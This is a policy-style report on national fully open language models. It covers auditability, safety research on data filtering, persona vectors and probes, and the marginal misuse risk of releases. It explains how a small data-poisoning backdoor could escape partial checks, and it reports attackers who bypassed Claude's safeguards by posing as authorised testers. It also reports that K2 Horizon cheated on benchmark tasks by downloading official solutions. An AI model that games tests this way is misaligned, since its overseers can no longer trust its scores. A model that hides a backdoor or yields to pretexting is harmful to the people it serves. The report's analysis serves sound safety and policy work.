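Supporters of full release can reply that even an imperfect check can keep developers honest, since a small chance of exposure may deter those with a reputation to protect. Zingg and colleagues doubt this. They argue that a software company would hesitate to ship a program that didn't match its published source because anyone could rebuild it and find out, and that the company would have much less reason to hesitate if nobody could rebuild it.

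Whether outsiders can check a fully open model depends on what the developer might lie about. Suppose an institute secretly trained its model on another trillion tokens of pirated books. At Apertus's training speed, that would take nearly 400,000 extra processor hours on a shared public machine, and the operator's records ought to show them. About a hundred people are named on the Apertus report, and some of them would have to keep the extra training secret. The model might also reproduce a passage that does not appear in the published data.

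That last clue is weaker for Apertus than for most models, because its developers used the Goldfish objective to make it less likely to repeat training text word for word. The method protects authors whose work is in the published data, but it would also help to conceal any training text left out of that data. Statistical tests of whether a large model was trained on a particular document are generally unreliable too.

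Ignoring website owners' opt-outs would carry a different risk. If the developers published pages whose owners had opted out, anyone could find them, and the developers could hardly blame an outsider because they had applied the filter themselves. If they left those pages out of the published data, they would have to keep a second collection and rely on everyone on the project to keep it secret. A public institute would be taking a large risk for a slightly better model.

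A backdoor is much easier to hide. Training on the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have taken one of the Swiss processors less than ten minutes. A single employee could add that many documents without noticeably changing the electricity bill or the test scores. If someone found them, the developer could claim they had come from the web. Partial checks do little to deter this kind of tampering.

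Partial checks are therefore most useful to people worried about copyright, privacy or inflated test scores. They are much less useful to a ministry worried about sabotage, which still has to decide whether it trusts the people and institutions that built the model. It may have better reasons to trust ETH Zurich and EPFL than a foreign company it knows little about. It can also limit the damage a hidden behaviour could do, for instance by keeping the model away from systems where a single bad output would be dangerous.

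## What safety research has gained from these models

Auditors check whether a developer has told the truth about a model, while safety researchers mostly accept the developer's account and study how training gave the model its abilities and faults. Which published parts they need depends on the question. They can use the weights to record and change a model's internal calculations, the training data to look for the text behind a particular answer, and checkpoints to find out when a trait appeared. To learn what caused the trait, they have to retrain the model with one thing changed, which requires the data, the code and the settings.

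Researchers can study internal calculations in any open-weight model, including the much stronger ones from Chinese and American companies. The other questions require more than weights, so national institutes that publish everything can contribute most there. Researchers have learned a good deal from fully open models since 2025, but no government commissioned most of those models.

### Removing dangerous text before training

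*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data makes it hard to teach the model that material later. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the design of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The models differed mainly in how much biology text the team had removed from the training data.

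Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches the training documents for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The team compiled the blocklist with a Llama model from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. About 8 percent of the training documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document without using the classifier.

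The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The team also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

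The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text.

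Ten thousand steps still take little computing power. One attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 at $2 per processor hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power. The makers of the WMDP tests reported spending over $200,000 on their questions and datasets, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Nobody knows how good an attacker's training text would have to be.

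The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a biology paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness is less serious because someone who can find the right paper can also read it.

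Filtering training data works much less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Other teams had removed toxic text and sometimes made their models easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of data filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical tokens within them. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about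 as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. With token filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing.

Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones, which counters the common worry that a model must know a subject to recognise a bad request. But the trend with size comes from small models. The largest that Rathi and Radford trained had about a quarter as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

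Later researchers have started to treat filtering as the baseline to improve on. *DETER* (2026) keeps the dangerous text and uses it during pretraining for occasional updates that suppress the subject. This is meant to make the subject harder to learn afterwards than if the model had never seen the text.

### Tracing an answer to its source

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Ai2, the developer of the OLMo models, built to search a model's training data for the wording of its answers. Searching quickly is difficult because the data run to trillions of tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons.

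*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the software matches an answer to the training data. The software first splits the answer into tokens. Then, starting at each new word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It trims runs that end in the middle of a word and discards any that lie inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the remaining matches included "performing at a young age and gained". That phrase could come from thousands of biographies, so the match is weak evidence of where the model learned her life story.

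*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports another weakness of exact matching. The paper tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables, a change someone might make to hide a copy. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files share.

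For safety work, the tool is therefore best at showing that a model has repeated text, but it can't show that a document caused an answer. It would probably find fewer long matches for Apertus, whose developers trained it not to repeat text word for word.

The Swiss developers used their own data to investigate a fault in Apertus 1.5. Unlike version 1.0, the model sometimes claims that another company made it, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training examples and found none that gave another developer's identity. The open data therefore helped rule out the simplest explanation, but did not identify the cause. They suspect text by other models in the web data, or published reasoning examples that they had included in training. Earlier research had found that a model can adopt the identity of the model that wrote its training examples, even after every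 mention of that identity has been deleted.

### When a trait appears

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used checkpoints to find out when a model learns to play an evil character. They work at EPFL, which helped build Apertus, but they ran their main experiments on OLMo 3 7B.

A model before post-training does not reliably follow instructions, so the team gave it text to continue about a man called Alex who means to cause harm, and similar text in which he is harmless. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. For the rest, the team recorded the activations, the numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next, and subtracted one average from the other:

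v = average activations (evil) − average activations (harmless)

The result, v, is called a persona vector. To test it, the researchers added it to the activations while the model wrote about something neutral:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, μ for their usual size, ‖v‖ for the length of the vector and c for the strength of the push. Dividing by the length and multiplying by μ keeps the push in proportion to the activations as they grow during training. If the model's answers become more evil, the vector has captured something the model uses.

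The researchers did this at 17 checkpoints for four traits: evil, flattery, rudeness and humour. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. The traits may exist earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. Evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. An early vector pointed in a rather different direction from the final one but could still steer the finished assistant.

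Post-training had reduced the model's tendencies toward evil and flattery without removing them. Most of the reduction came when Ai2 trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, the same type of training that made Apertus 1.5 refuse far more requests. The early appearance of these tendencies in training may also help explain why filtering fails against toxicity. If a model learns to imitate cruel people from its first few billion tokens of ordinary web text, a developer would have to remove a great deal of text to prevent it.

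Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on the smaller Apertus model and found the same general pattern, despite its different data and training recipe. They could not confirm such an early start because the published Apertus checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, compared with about 4 billion for OLMo 3, and the first one comes after 1.4 percent of pretraining.

Researchers have also used checkpoints to find changes that ordinary tests miss. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between ways of answering during pretraining. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the labels in eight sets of classification examples, so that a model had to choose between following the examples and repeating what it had memorised. In others, it had to choose between a true answer and one that only sounded true. OLMo 3 32B and both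 sizes of Apertus switched repeatedly, even though the Apertus models' scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its test scores could therefore unknowingly pick one with a worse way of answering.

### Looking inside Apertus

The Swiss team launched a website, Apertus Claritas, alongside version 1.5 of its models to collect studies of what happens inside them, including failed studies. Several of these studies use probes, small classifiers that predict what a model is about to do from its activations.

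One probe predicts whether the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model is making something up. Other researchers had built such probes for Llama 3.1 8B, but the method failed on Apertus at first. Xu and colleagues traced the failure to activations that grow about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After they corrected for this, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90, which means it scores a random invented statement higher than a random correct one 90 percent of the time. The developers of Apertus also used the diagnosis to reconsider a training setting for version 1.5.

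A second probe detects that the model is about to get stuck repeating itself, before any repetition appears in the text. In principle, software could use that warning to intervene while the model is still writing. Other studies on the site cover bias, emotional personas and how less common languages depend on related major ones. The developers say they do not claim to understand the models' internal behaviour.

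Most of this research needed only the model weights. It mainly benefits Apertus's own users, since a warning system built for Llama would not have worked on Apertus without repair.

### How much of this work uses national models

National models have so far played a small part in safety research. The table lists the studies above and two others. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses Pythia's checkpoints to study how predictable training is. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) compares a model's activations on different kinds of tests.

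| Study | Main models | Use of a national model |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | New models on a Pythia design | None |
| Rathi and Radford | New models up to 1.8B | None |
| Liu, Blanton and colleagues | OLMo | None |
| *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* | Pythia | None |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 8B, as a second model |
| *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* | OLMo 3 32B | Apertus 8B and 70B, in an appendix |
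| *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* | OLMo | Apertus 8B, as a second model |
| Apertus Claritas studies | Apertus | Main subject |

The table is a selection, so it can't give the exact national share of safety research, but it does show a consistent pattern. Apertus is the only national model in it, and apart from the studies on Apertus's own website, researchers used the model to check results they had already found in an American one. The UK government contributed staff to *Deep Ignorance*, as well as time on a public supercomputer, which the researchers used for the attacks.

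Other evidence supports this. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses Pythia and OLMo as its examples of checkpoint collections that let researchers follow a model's development. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose OLMo 3 partly because it was among the most downloaded models with public checkpoints. When CSCS described the uses of the first Apertus in July 2026, it mentioned translation, journalism and medical models.

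Researchers have practical reasons for this choice. Pythia comes in many sizes, from 14 million parameters upwards, with 154 checkpoints each, so a student with a single processor can study how a trait changes with size. Apertus comes in two sizes. Its Swiss team has also released 16 compact versions, but made them by compressing and imitating larger models, so they can't replace small models trained the same way as the large ones. National models are also newer. Liu and colleagues at LLM-jp hope their release will help explain how training shapes a model's biases and safety, but they published LLM-jp-4 only in October 2026.

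A second fully open model is useful because a finding that holds only for OLMo may be an accident of Ai2's data or settings. The Apertus replication makes it much less likely that the persona results are such an accident, and it cost far less than training another model.

### Whether small models can stand in for frontier models

The main objection to this research is that it studies the wrong models. The failures that worry safety researchers most include deceiving a tester and working around restrictions during a long task. A model has to be quite capable to do either. Xu and colleagues say they did not design the post-training of Apertus 1.5 for work as an agent, and they did not test how it uses tools over several turns, so it would be a poor subject for studying how agents misbehave.

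The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* stopped training once the models passed 50 percent on the standard biology test, only a little above the 46 percent that comes from picking the longest answer. The results show that filtering can keep facts out of a weak model, but not whether a much stronger model would work out those facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge.

Defenders of the research reply that outsiders cannot do causal experiments on frontier models. Even with Kimi K3's weights, they cannot find out what the model would have been like without certain documents. Companies could run the experiment themselves, and several say they filter their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Small open experiments therefore provide much of the public evidence on whether a safeguard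 used in frontier models works.

This reply is good for questions about knowledge and memory, which small models also have, but weak for questions about deception by capable agents. Researchers who study such deception need access to the strongest models, and a better training recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model will not give them that access.

Some findings have held across a range of model sizes. Apertus switched between ways of answering at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion result is the clearest case of a national model adding something OLMo could not, since the largest OLMo model has 32 billion. Souly and colleagues found that it took about the same number of documents to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

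The evidence on filtering is mixed. Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, and it worked on a different subject at 6.9 billion, but other researchers found it ineffective on OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work. The persona results have carried over to another recipe, but only between models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

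National institutes could help most with larger models, but retraining these is expensive. By the usual formula, each *Deep Ignorance* model took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a three-hundredth of what the larger Apertus model needed. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, each would cost roughly $40,000, against $12 million to $18 million for repeating Apertus. EPFL and its partners, in their 2025 report, listed the effect of particular parts of the data on abilities, fairness and memorisation as a subject for later research, but a full retraining for each part would be too expensive.

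Researchers can run such experiments more cheaply by resuming training from a checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, if the developer has kept the optimiser's records. These records make up about 90 percent of a full checkpoint. Xu and colleagues kept them only at the end of each training phase, which reduced the other checkpoints of the larger model from 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes. To support this research, an institute could keep full checkpoints at a few more points in training.

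An institute could also build experiments into its main training run. The Swiss team did this by planting book passages in the training data, which let it measure the effect of repetition without training the larger model twice. Outside researchers could propose similar tests for the next version of Apertus, but only before training starts.

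## Do national releases add to misuse?

Anyone can download an open model, which lets safety researchers study it but also lets people misuse it. Supporters of release argue that withholding one model achieves little when equally capable models are already public. Whether that is true of a particular national model depends on the type of harm and on what attackers already have.

### The test of marginal risk

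*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow. The paper sets out six steps for measuring it. An analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easy it would be to defend against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

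Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that the studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risk was low. Several of the 25 co-authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

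They also assessed two harms themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can fine-tune an open image model on pictures of a particular person and run it on a laptop. Apertus, LLM-jp-4, K2 Horizon and Prelude generate only text, so they add nothing to the second harm.

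For a decision about one release, the steps come down to four questions:

1. What is the harm, and who would cause it?
2. What is the best model those people can already use for it?
3. What would the new model add?
4. Which defences would still stand in the way?

The second and third questions can be put as a formula. Let *a* be how well the best available model does a harmful task and *b* how well the new one does it. An attacker will use whichever is better, so

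extra ability = max(0, b − a)

If the new model is worse, its release adds no ability, even if the model would have been dangerous on its own. But *a* covers only the models that a given attacker can actually use, so it may exclude one that needs a data centre, writes poor Romansh, or runs on the servers of a company that closes suspicious accounts.

Analysts can also choose an earlier baseline. A government worried about small increases adding up could compare each new model with the best one available two years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such alternatives, but add that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any unforeseen harms.

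### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in hacking, where *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. It ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

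Both estimates of the gap may be too low, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be closer to seven or eight months. However, some private testers may have exaggerated the gap by running the open models through outside hosting companies that served them poorly.

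An open model that matched the closed frontier would therefore give attackers an ability several months before other open models reached it. Most national models are far less capable. In August 2026, CNAS placed all those trained from scratch far behind the frontier. Liu and colleagues claim only that LLM-jp-4 matches open-weight models of similar size, which by the formula adds nothing. Apertus 1.0 was well behind such models on coding and mathematics. When version 1.5 came out, the project's co-leader Imanol Schlag told EPFL that it does not aim to compete with frontier models.

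The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released its largest K2 Horizon model two weeks after CNAS published that judgement, and this model is much closer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's technical report, compares the model with four other open-weight models and three closed ones.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | Best other open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified, long tasks with software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM-5.2) | 71.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
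| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 80.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| SWE-bench Pro, software repair | 42.6 | 46.7 (GLM-5.2) | 48.8 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.3 | 92.9 (MiniMax M3) | 91.1 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM-5.2) | 41.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM-5.2) | 22.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

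K2 Horizon leads the open-weight models on tool use but is a little behind on programming and well behind on hard science. The comparison makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. The institute left out GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which were both public, or due to be, before K2 Horizon came out. The institute's researchers also audited the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that had passed and found 24 in which the model had cheated, for example by downloading the official solution. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2 to 66.9.

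### What attackers have used

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with open models. Their low estimate of that harm is now out of date, because hackers have since used DeepSeek's models in real attacks.

The best-documented case began on 17 October 2026. A China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that one of the group's controllers directed attacks in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

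The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that splits an intrusion into jobs for several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group ran it mainly on DeepSeek, and a human operator gave instructions in Mandarin. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to operate inside nine of the targeted organisations, fewer than one in twenty, though it may have missed others.

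The case shows that AI helps attackers cover more targets at once, but it is weaker evidence about open weights. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM" but does not specify whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for its online service. If it used the service, a closed model offered on the same terms would have worked just as well. ARTEX's documentation suggests that the tool can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

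Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, describes four groups that relied largely on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, between May and August. They often got past its safeguards by presenting their work as authorised security testing. The best model available to an attacker can therefore be a closed one, at least until its provider notices the misuse.

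Open weights have an advantage for hackers, who can run such models on their own machines and change the settings, as the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson note. Nobody has measured how many attacks this makes possible. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. That increase also reflects anything else that changed in the period, and the groups might have achieved much the same with another company's model.

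Researchers identified models from DeepSeek and Anthropic in these campaigns. Attackers who can choose freely probably pick strong, familiar models. But a few campaigns are weak evidence of how people use Apertus or K2 Horizon, since an institute cannot see what happens to a downloaded copy.

### Prelude 9B and bulk fraud

A criminal who wants to send thousands of messages that appear to come from a bank needs fluent text but little expertise, so a small model is enough. When OpenEuroLLM published Prelude 9B, with 9.1 billion parameters, in December 2026, the criminal could already download several finished assistants of about that size. One was K2 Horizon's own 7B model, which has 9.0 billion parameters despite its name. *K2-Horizon* compares it with models from Alibaba, Google and IBM, and it was the strongest on most tests.

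| Test | K2 Horizon 7B | Granite 4.2 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 72.4 | 47.7 | 50.8 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 18.4 | 29.2 | 27.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 63.1 | 80.6 | 75.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

Prelude is a poor substitute for any of them. It has had no post-training, so a criminal would first have to train it to follow instructions. By the usual formula, the institute also used about twice as much compute to pretrain its 7B model as OpenEuroLLM used for Prelude.

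Prelude's lack of refusals probably does little to attract people who want to misuse a model. Removing another small model's refusals takes only brief fine-tuning, which is probably less work than turning Prelude into a usable assistant. A request for an ordinary-looking message from a bank may not trigger a refusal at all.

The defences against this fraud do not depend on which model wrote the message. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch phishing whether a person or a program wrote it. Banks can question an unusual payment whatever led the customer to make it. Prelude's marginal risk for this harm is close to zero in a language that the other small models write well.

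### K2 Horizon 375B and network intrusion

A group like VAPOR PANDA needs a much more capable model, one that can work at a command line for hours, try another approach when one fails, and keep track of what it has found. The largest K2 Horizon model, which the institute released openly on 3 September 2026, can do a good deal of this. An attacker would compare it with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released as an open-weight model in August.

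On command-line work, K2 Horizon is about 8 points behind the older GLM-5.2, so it is presumably at least as far behind GLM-5.3. On long tasks with software tools, it beats GLM-5.2 by 5 points. *K2-Horizon* reports how often the model refuses to help attack computer systems, but not how well it can attack them, so these scores are indirect evidence. They suggest the release added little to what a well-equipped attacker could already do, though the model's lead on tool use makes some addition hard to rule out.

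K2 Horizon is also somewhat cheaper to run. It has 375 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2 and 428 billion for MiniMax M3. Uncompressed, it takes about 706 gigabytes of memory, and the institute's most compressed version takes 214. Both versions need data-centre processors, so people who could not already rent a server still cannot use the model for intrusion.

Defenders can use the same measures against K2 Horizon as against DeepSeek. After the October campaign, CrowdStrike advised organisations to patch internet-facing equipment, replace exposed keys and watch for traces of ARTEX. But defenders now have less time to respond. iTnews cites a Microsoft finding that another China-aligned group using ARTEX had in several cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours. Whichever model the attacker uses, a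 defence that relies on staff reading an alert the next morning will be too slow to stop such an attack.

For biological weapons, the second question is harder to answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main barrier, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. The two studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence about a 2026 release.

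K2 Horizon probably adds little to the risk that people get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the institute has not shown this, and the newer evidence is indirect. The model is behind other open-weight models on general science, and Meta's tests in April 2026 had already found an open model that scored slightly higher than Meta's withheld Muse Spark on the hardest steps of a biological attack. The institute states that its safety evaluation did not cover help with these weapons, and general science scores are a poor substitute because a model can be weak in physics and strong in virology.

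### Languages with few speakers

Strong general models write some languages badly, so a national model may be the best one available for those languages even though it is weak overall. For example, Apertus translates Romansh better than Llama 3.3 does. Someone who wanted to send many Romansh speakers false news or fake invoices could have a reason to choose Apertus.

National models can also become much better at a narrow language task with a little further training. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino's fine-tuned copy of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. A propagandist with good examples could fine-tune the same weights for propaganda.

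However, a country's own model is not always the best in its language. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tested models on questions that require searching Korean websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 45.7 percent correctly, and the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 30 percent. The best Korean open model, with 236 billion parameters, scored 10.3 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion. This suggests that an attacker working in Korean would do better with a foreign model, although searching the web is a different skill from writing persuasively. Korean also has tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, so the result may not apply to languages with less.

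The exception therefore probably applies only to languages that the big developers neglect. These languages have few readers, which limits what a fraudster can earn but not what a hostile government might pay to sway a local vote. Such a government could also hire native speakers, so the model would only save it wages. Defence may be the weakest point, since companies have little reason to build good spam filters for Romansh, though the same open model could help someone else build one.

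### Models for modest hardware

An attacker who wants to leave no records with a cloud company needs a model that runs on their own computer. The small K2 Horizon models may therefore add more to misuse than the largest one. The 7B model beats the next best model of its size by about 22 points on software repair and 15 on command-line work, and the 3.7B model leads its class by similar margins. The institute also publishes compressed versions for ordinary computers, and the strongest compression lowers the 7B model's average score on seven tests by only about 2 points.

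Some home computers can also run models with more than 9 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* lists an open-weight Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters that scores 79.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 44.6 for the 7B model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take about 13.5 gigabytes, less than those of the uncompressed 7B model. Compression would reduce its accuracy somewhat, and it would answer more slowly than the 7B model. Still, anyone with a good graphics card can already run a much stronger model, so the 7B model extends what is possible mainly on cheaper laptops.

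How much a national release adds to misuse depends on the harm. On an Apple desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, the institute's compressed 36-billion-parameter model writes about 60 tokens a second, enough for some 17,000 messages of 300 tokens a day. Hardware is therefore no obstacle to bulk fraud, but that was already true before K2 Horizon.

Automated intrusion needs much more computing power. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. A home computer that read 1,000 tokens a second would need 16 days, although software can save time by not processing the same text twice. Long sessions also need more memory. At its limit of about 512,000 tokens, the 7B model needs 72 gigabytes to store its intermediate results for the text, four times as much as it needs for its weights. Criminals who want to attack many networks at once will still have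 to rent or steal processors.

The 16 compact Apertus models raise less concern. They are unlikely to be more capable than the larger Apertus models they were trained to imitate, which are already less capable than the models others publish.

### Published recipes

The four questions so far compare finished models, but people can also learn from a fully open release how to make one. *K2-Horizon* lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints and 17 code repositories. These include most of what was still missing for the largest model at launch. For the later training stages, the institute has published the programs that generate the data but not the data itself.

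Anyone who wants to misuse K2 Horizon can get the finished weights for free, so they have no reason to retrain it. The largest model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. By the usual formula, that took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $5 million to $8 million at the cost per operation estimated for Apertus. This excludes the cost of experiments, post-training and generating synthetic text.

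A public training recipe is useful to someone who wants a model that nobody has published. If all developers filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, a group with several million dollars could still follow the recipe and leave out the filter. That group is more likely to be a government or a rich company than a gang, and a government would probably have its own engineers and so need the recipe less.

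Post-training code further reduces the effort needed for misuse, because people can apply it to weights that already exist. The institute trained separate versions of its largest model for searching, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, then merged them in a few minutes. All of that model's post-training took 13.3 days of running time on the institute's machines. Other people can use the same published software to teach a model new skills, including harmful ones, if they can build exercises whose answers a program can check. Computer security has many such exercises, since a program can usually check whether a break-in worked.

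How much K2 Horizon's recipe adds to misuse is uncertain, because parts of it rely on models that were already public. The institute generated most of the examples for the final round of fine-tuning with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which an attacker could use directly. The training software, which the institute has run at full scale, is a more original contribution, but its main users are likely to be other developers.

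### National models near the frontier

All of this depends on stronger open models being available, mostly from Chinese companies. Copies already in circulation will stay there, so *a* in the formula cannot fall. But it could stop rising if those companies withhold their best weights or publish models that are worse at hacking, as some began to do in late 2026. A national institute that kept improving its models at its usual pace could then end up with the most capable open model for some harmful task without changing its policy.

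K2 Horizon suggests that this is possible within a version or two. Its makers set out to show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", as the institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters, according to The Express Tribune. The better they succeed, the less they can argue that someone else has already released something stronger. They would instead need direct evidence about each serious harm.

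The institute could collect some of that evidence now by removing the refusals from K2 Horizon and GLM-5.3 with the same method, giving both models the same training in a dangerous subject, and comparing them on tests of hacking and biology. If K2 Horizon scored lower, the institute would have a measurement to support the argument from marginal risk. The test would also show whether K2 Horizon was ahead before the institute published its successor.

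## How well national models serve and protect their users

Most people who use a national model, such as teachers planning a lesson or residents trying to understand a tax form, will not want to misuse it. Governments claim that a model built at home handles these users' language and customs better than a foreign one. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok stating that countries must own the development of models if the models are to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values", according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Governments also claim that a home-built model is safer to deploy. Fulcrum illustrates the concern behind this claim with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned after a new feature let users make sexualised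 images of women and children without their consent.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from Seoul National University, tested both claims on ten models in six languages. The paper defines a model as sovereign if a domestic company or institution built it with local data and presented it as a national alternative to the dominant models. The definition includes Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. The American models used for comparison were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Only one of the developers, AI Sweden, is a national research centre.

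### Exam questions in six languages

The researchers collected 787 multiple-choice questions, between 100 and 227 per language, from naturalisation tests, school and civil service exams, and quiz sites. The table compares each of six models with GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 model on the questions closest to that model's home country.

| Model | Questions | Percent correct | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
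|---|---|---|---|---|
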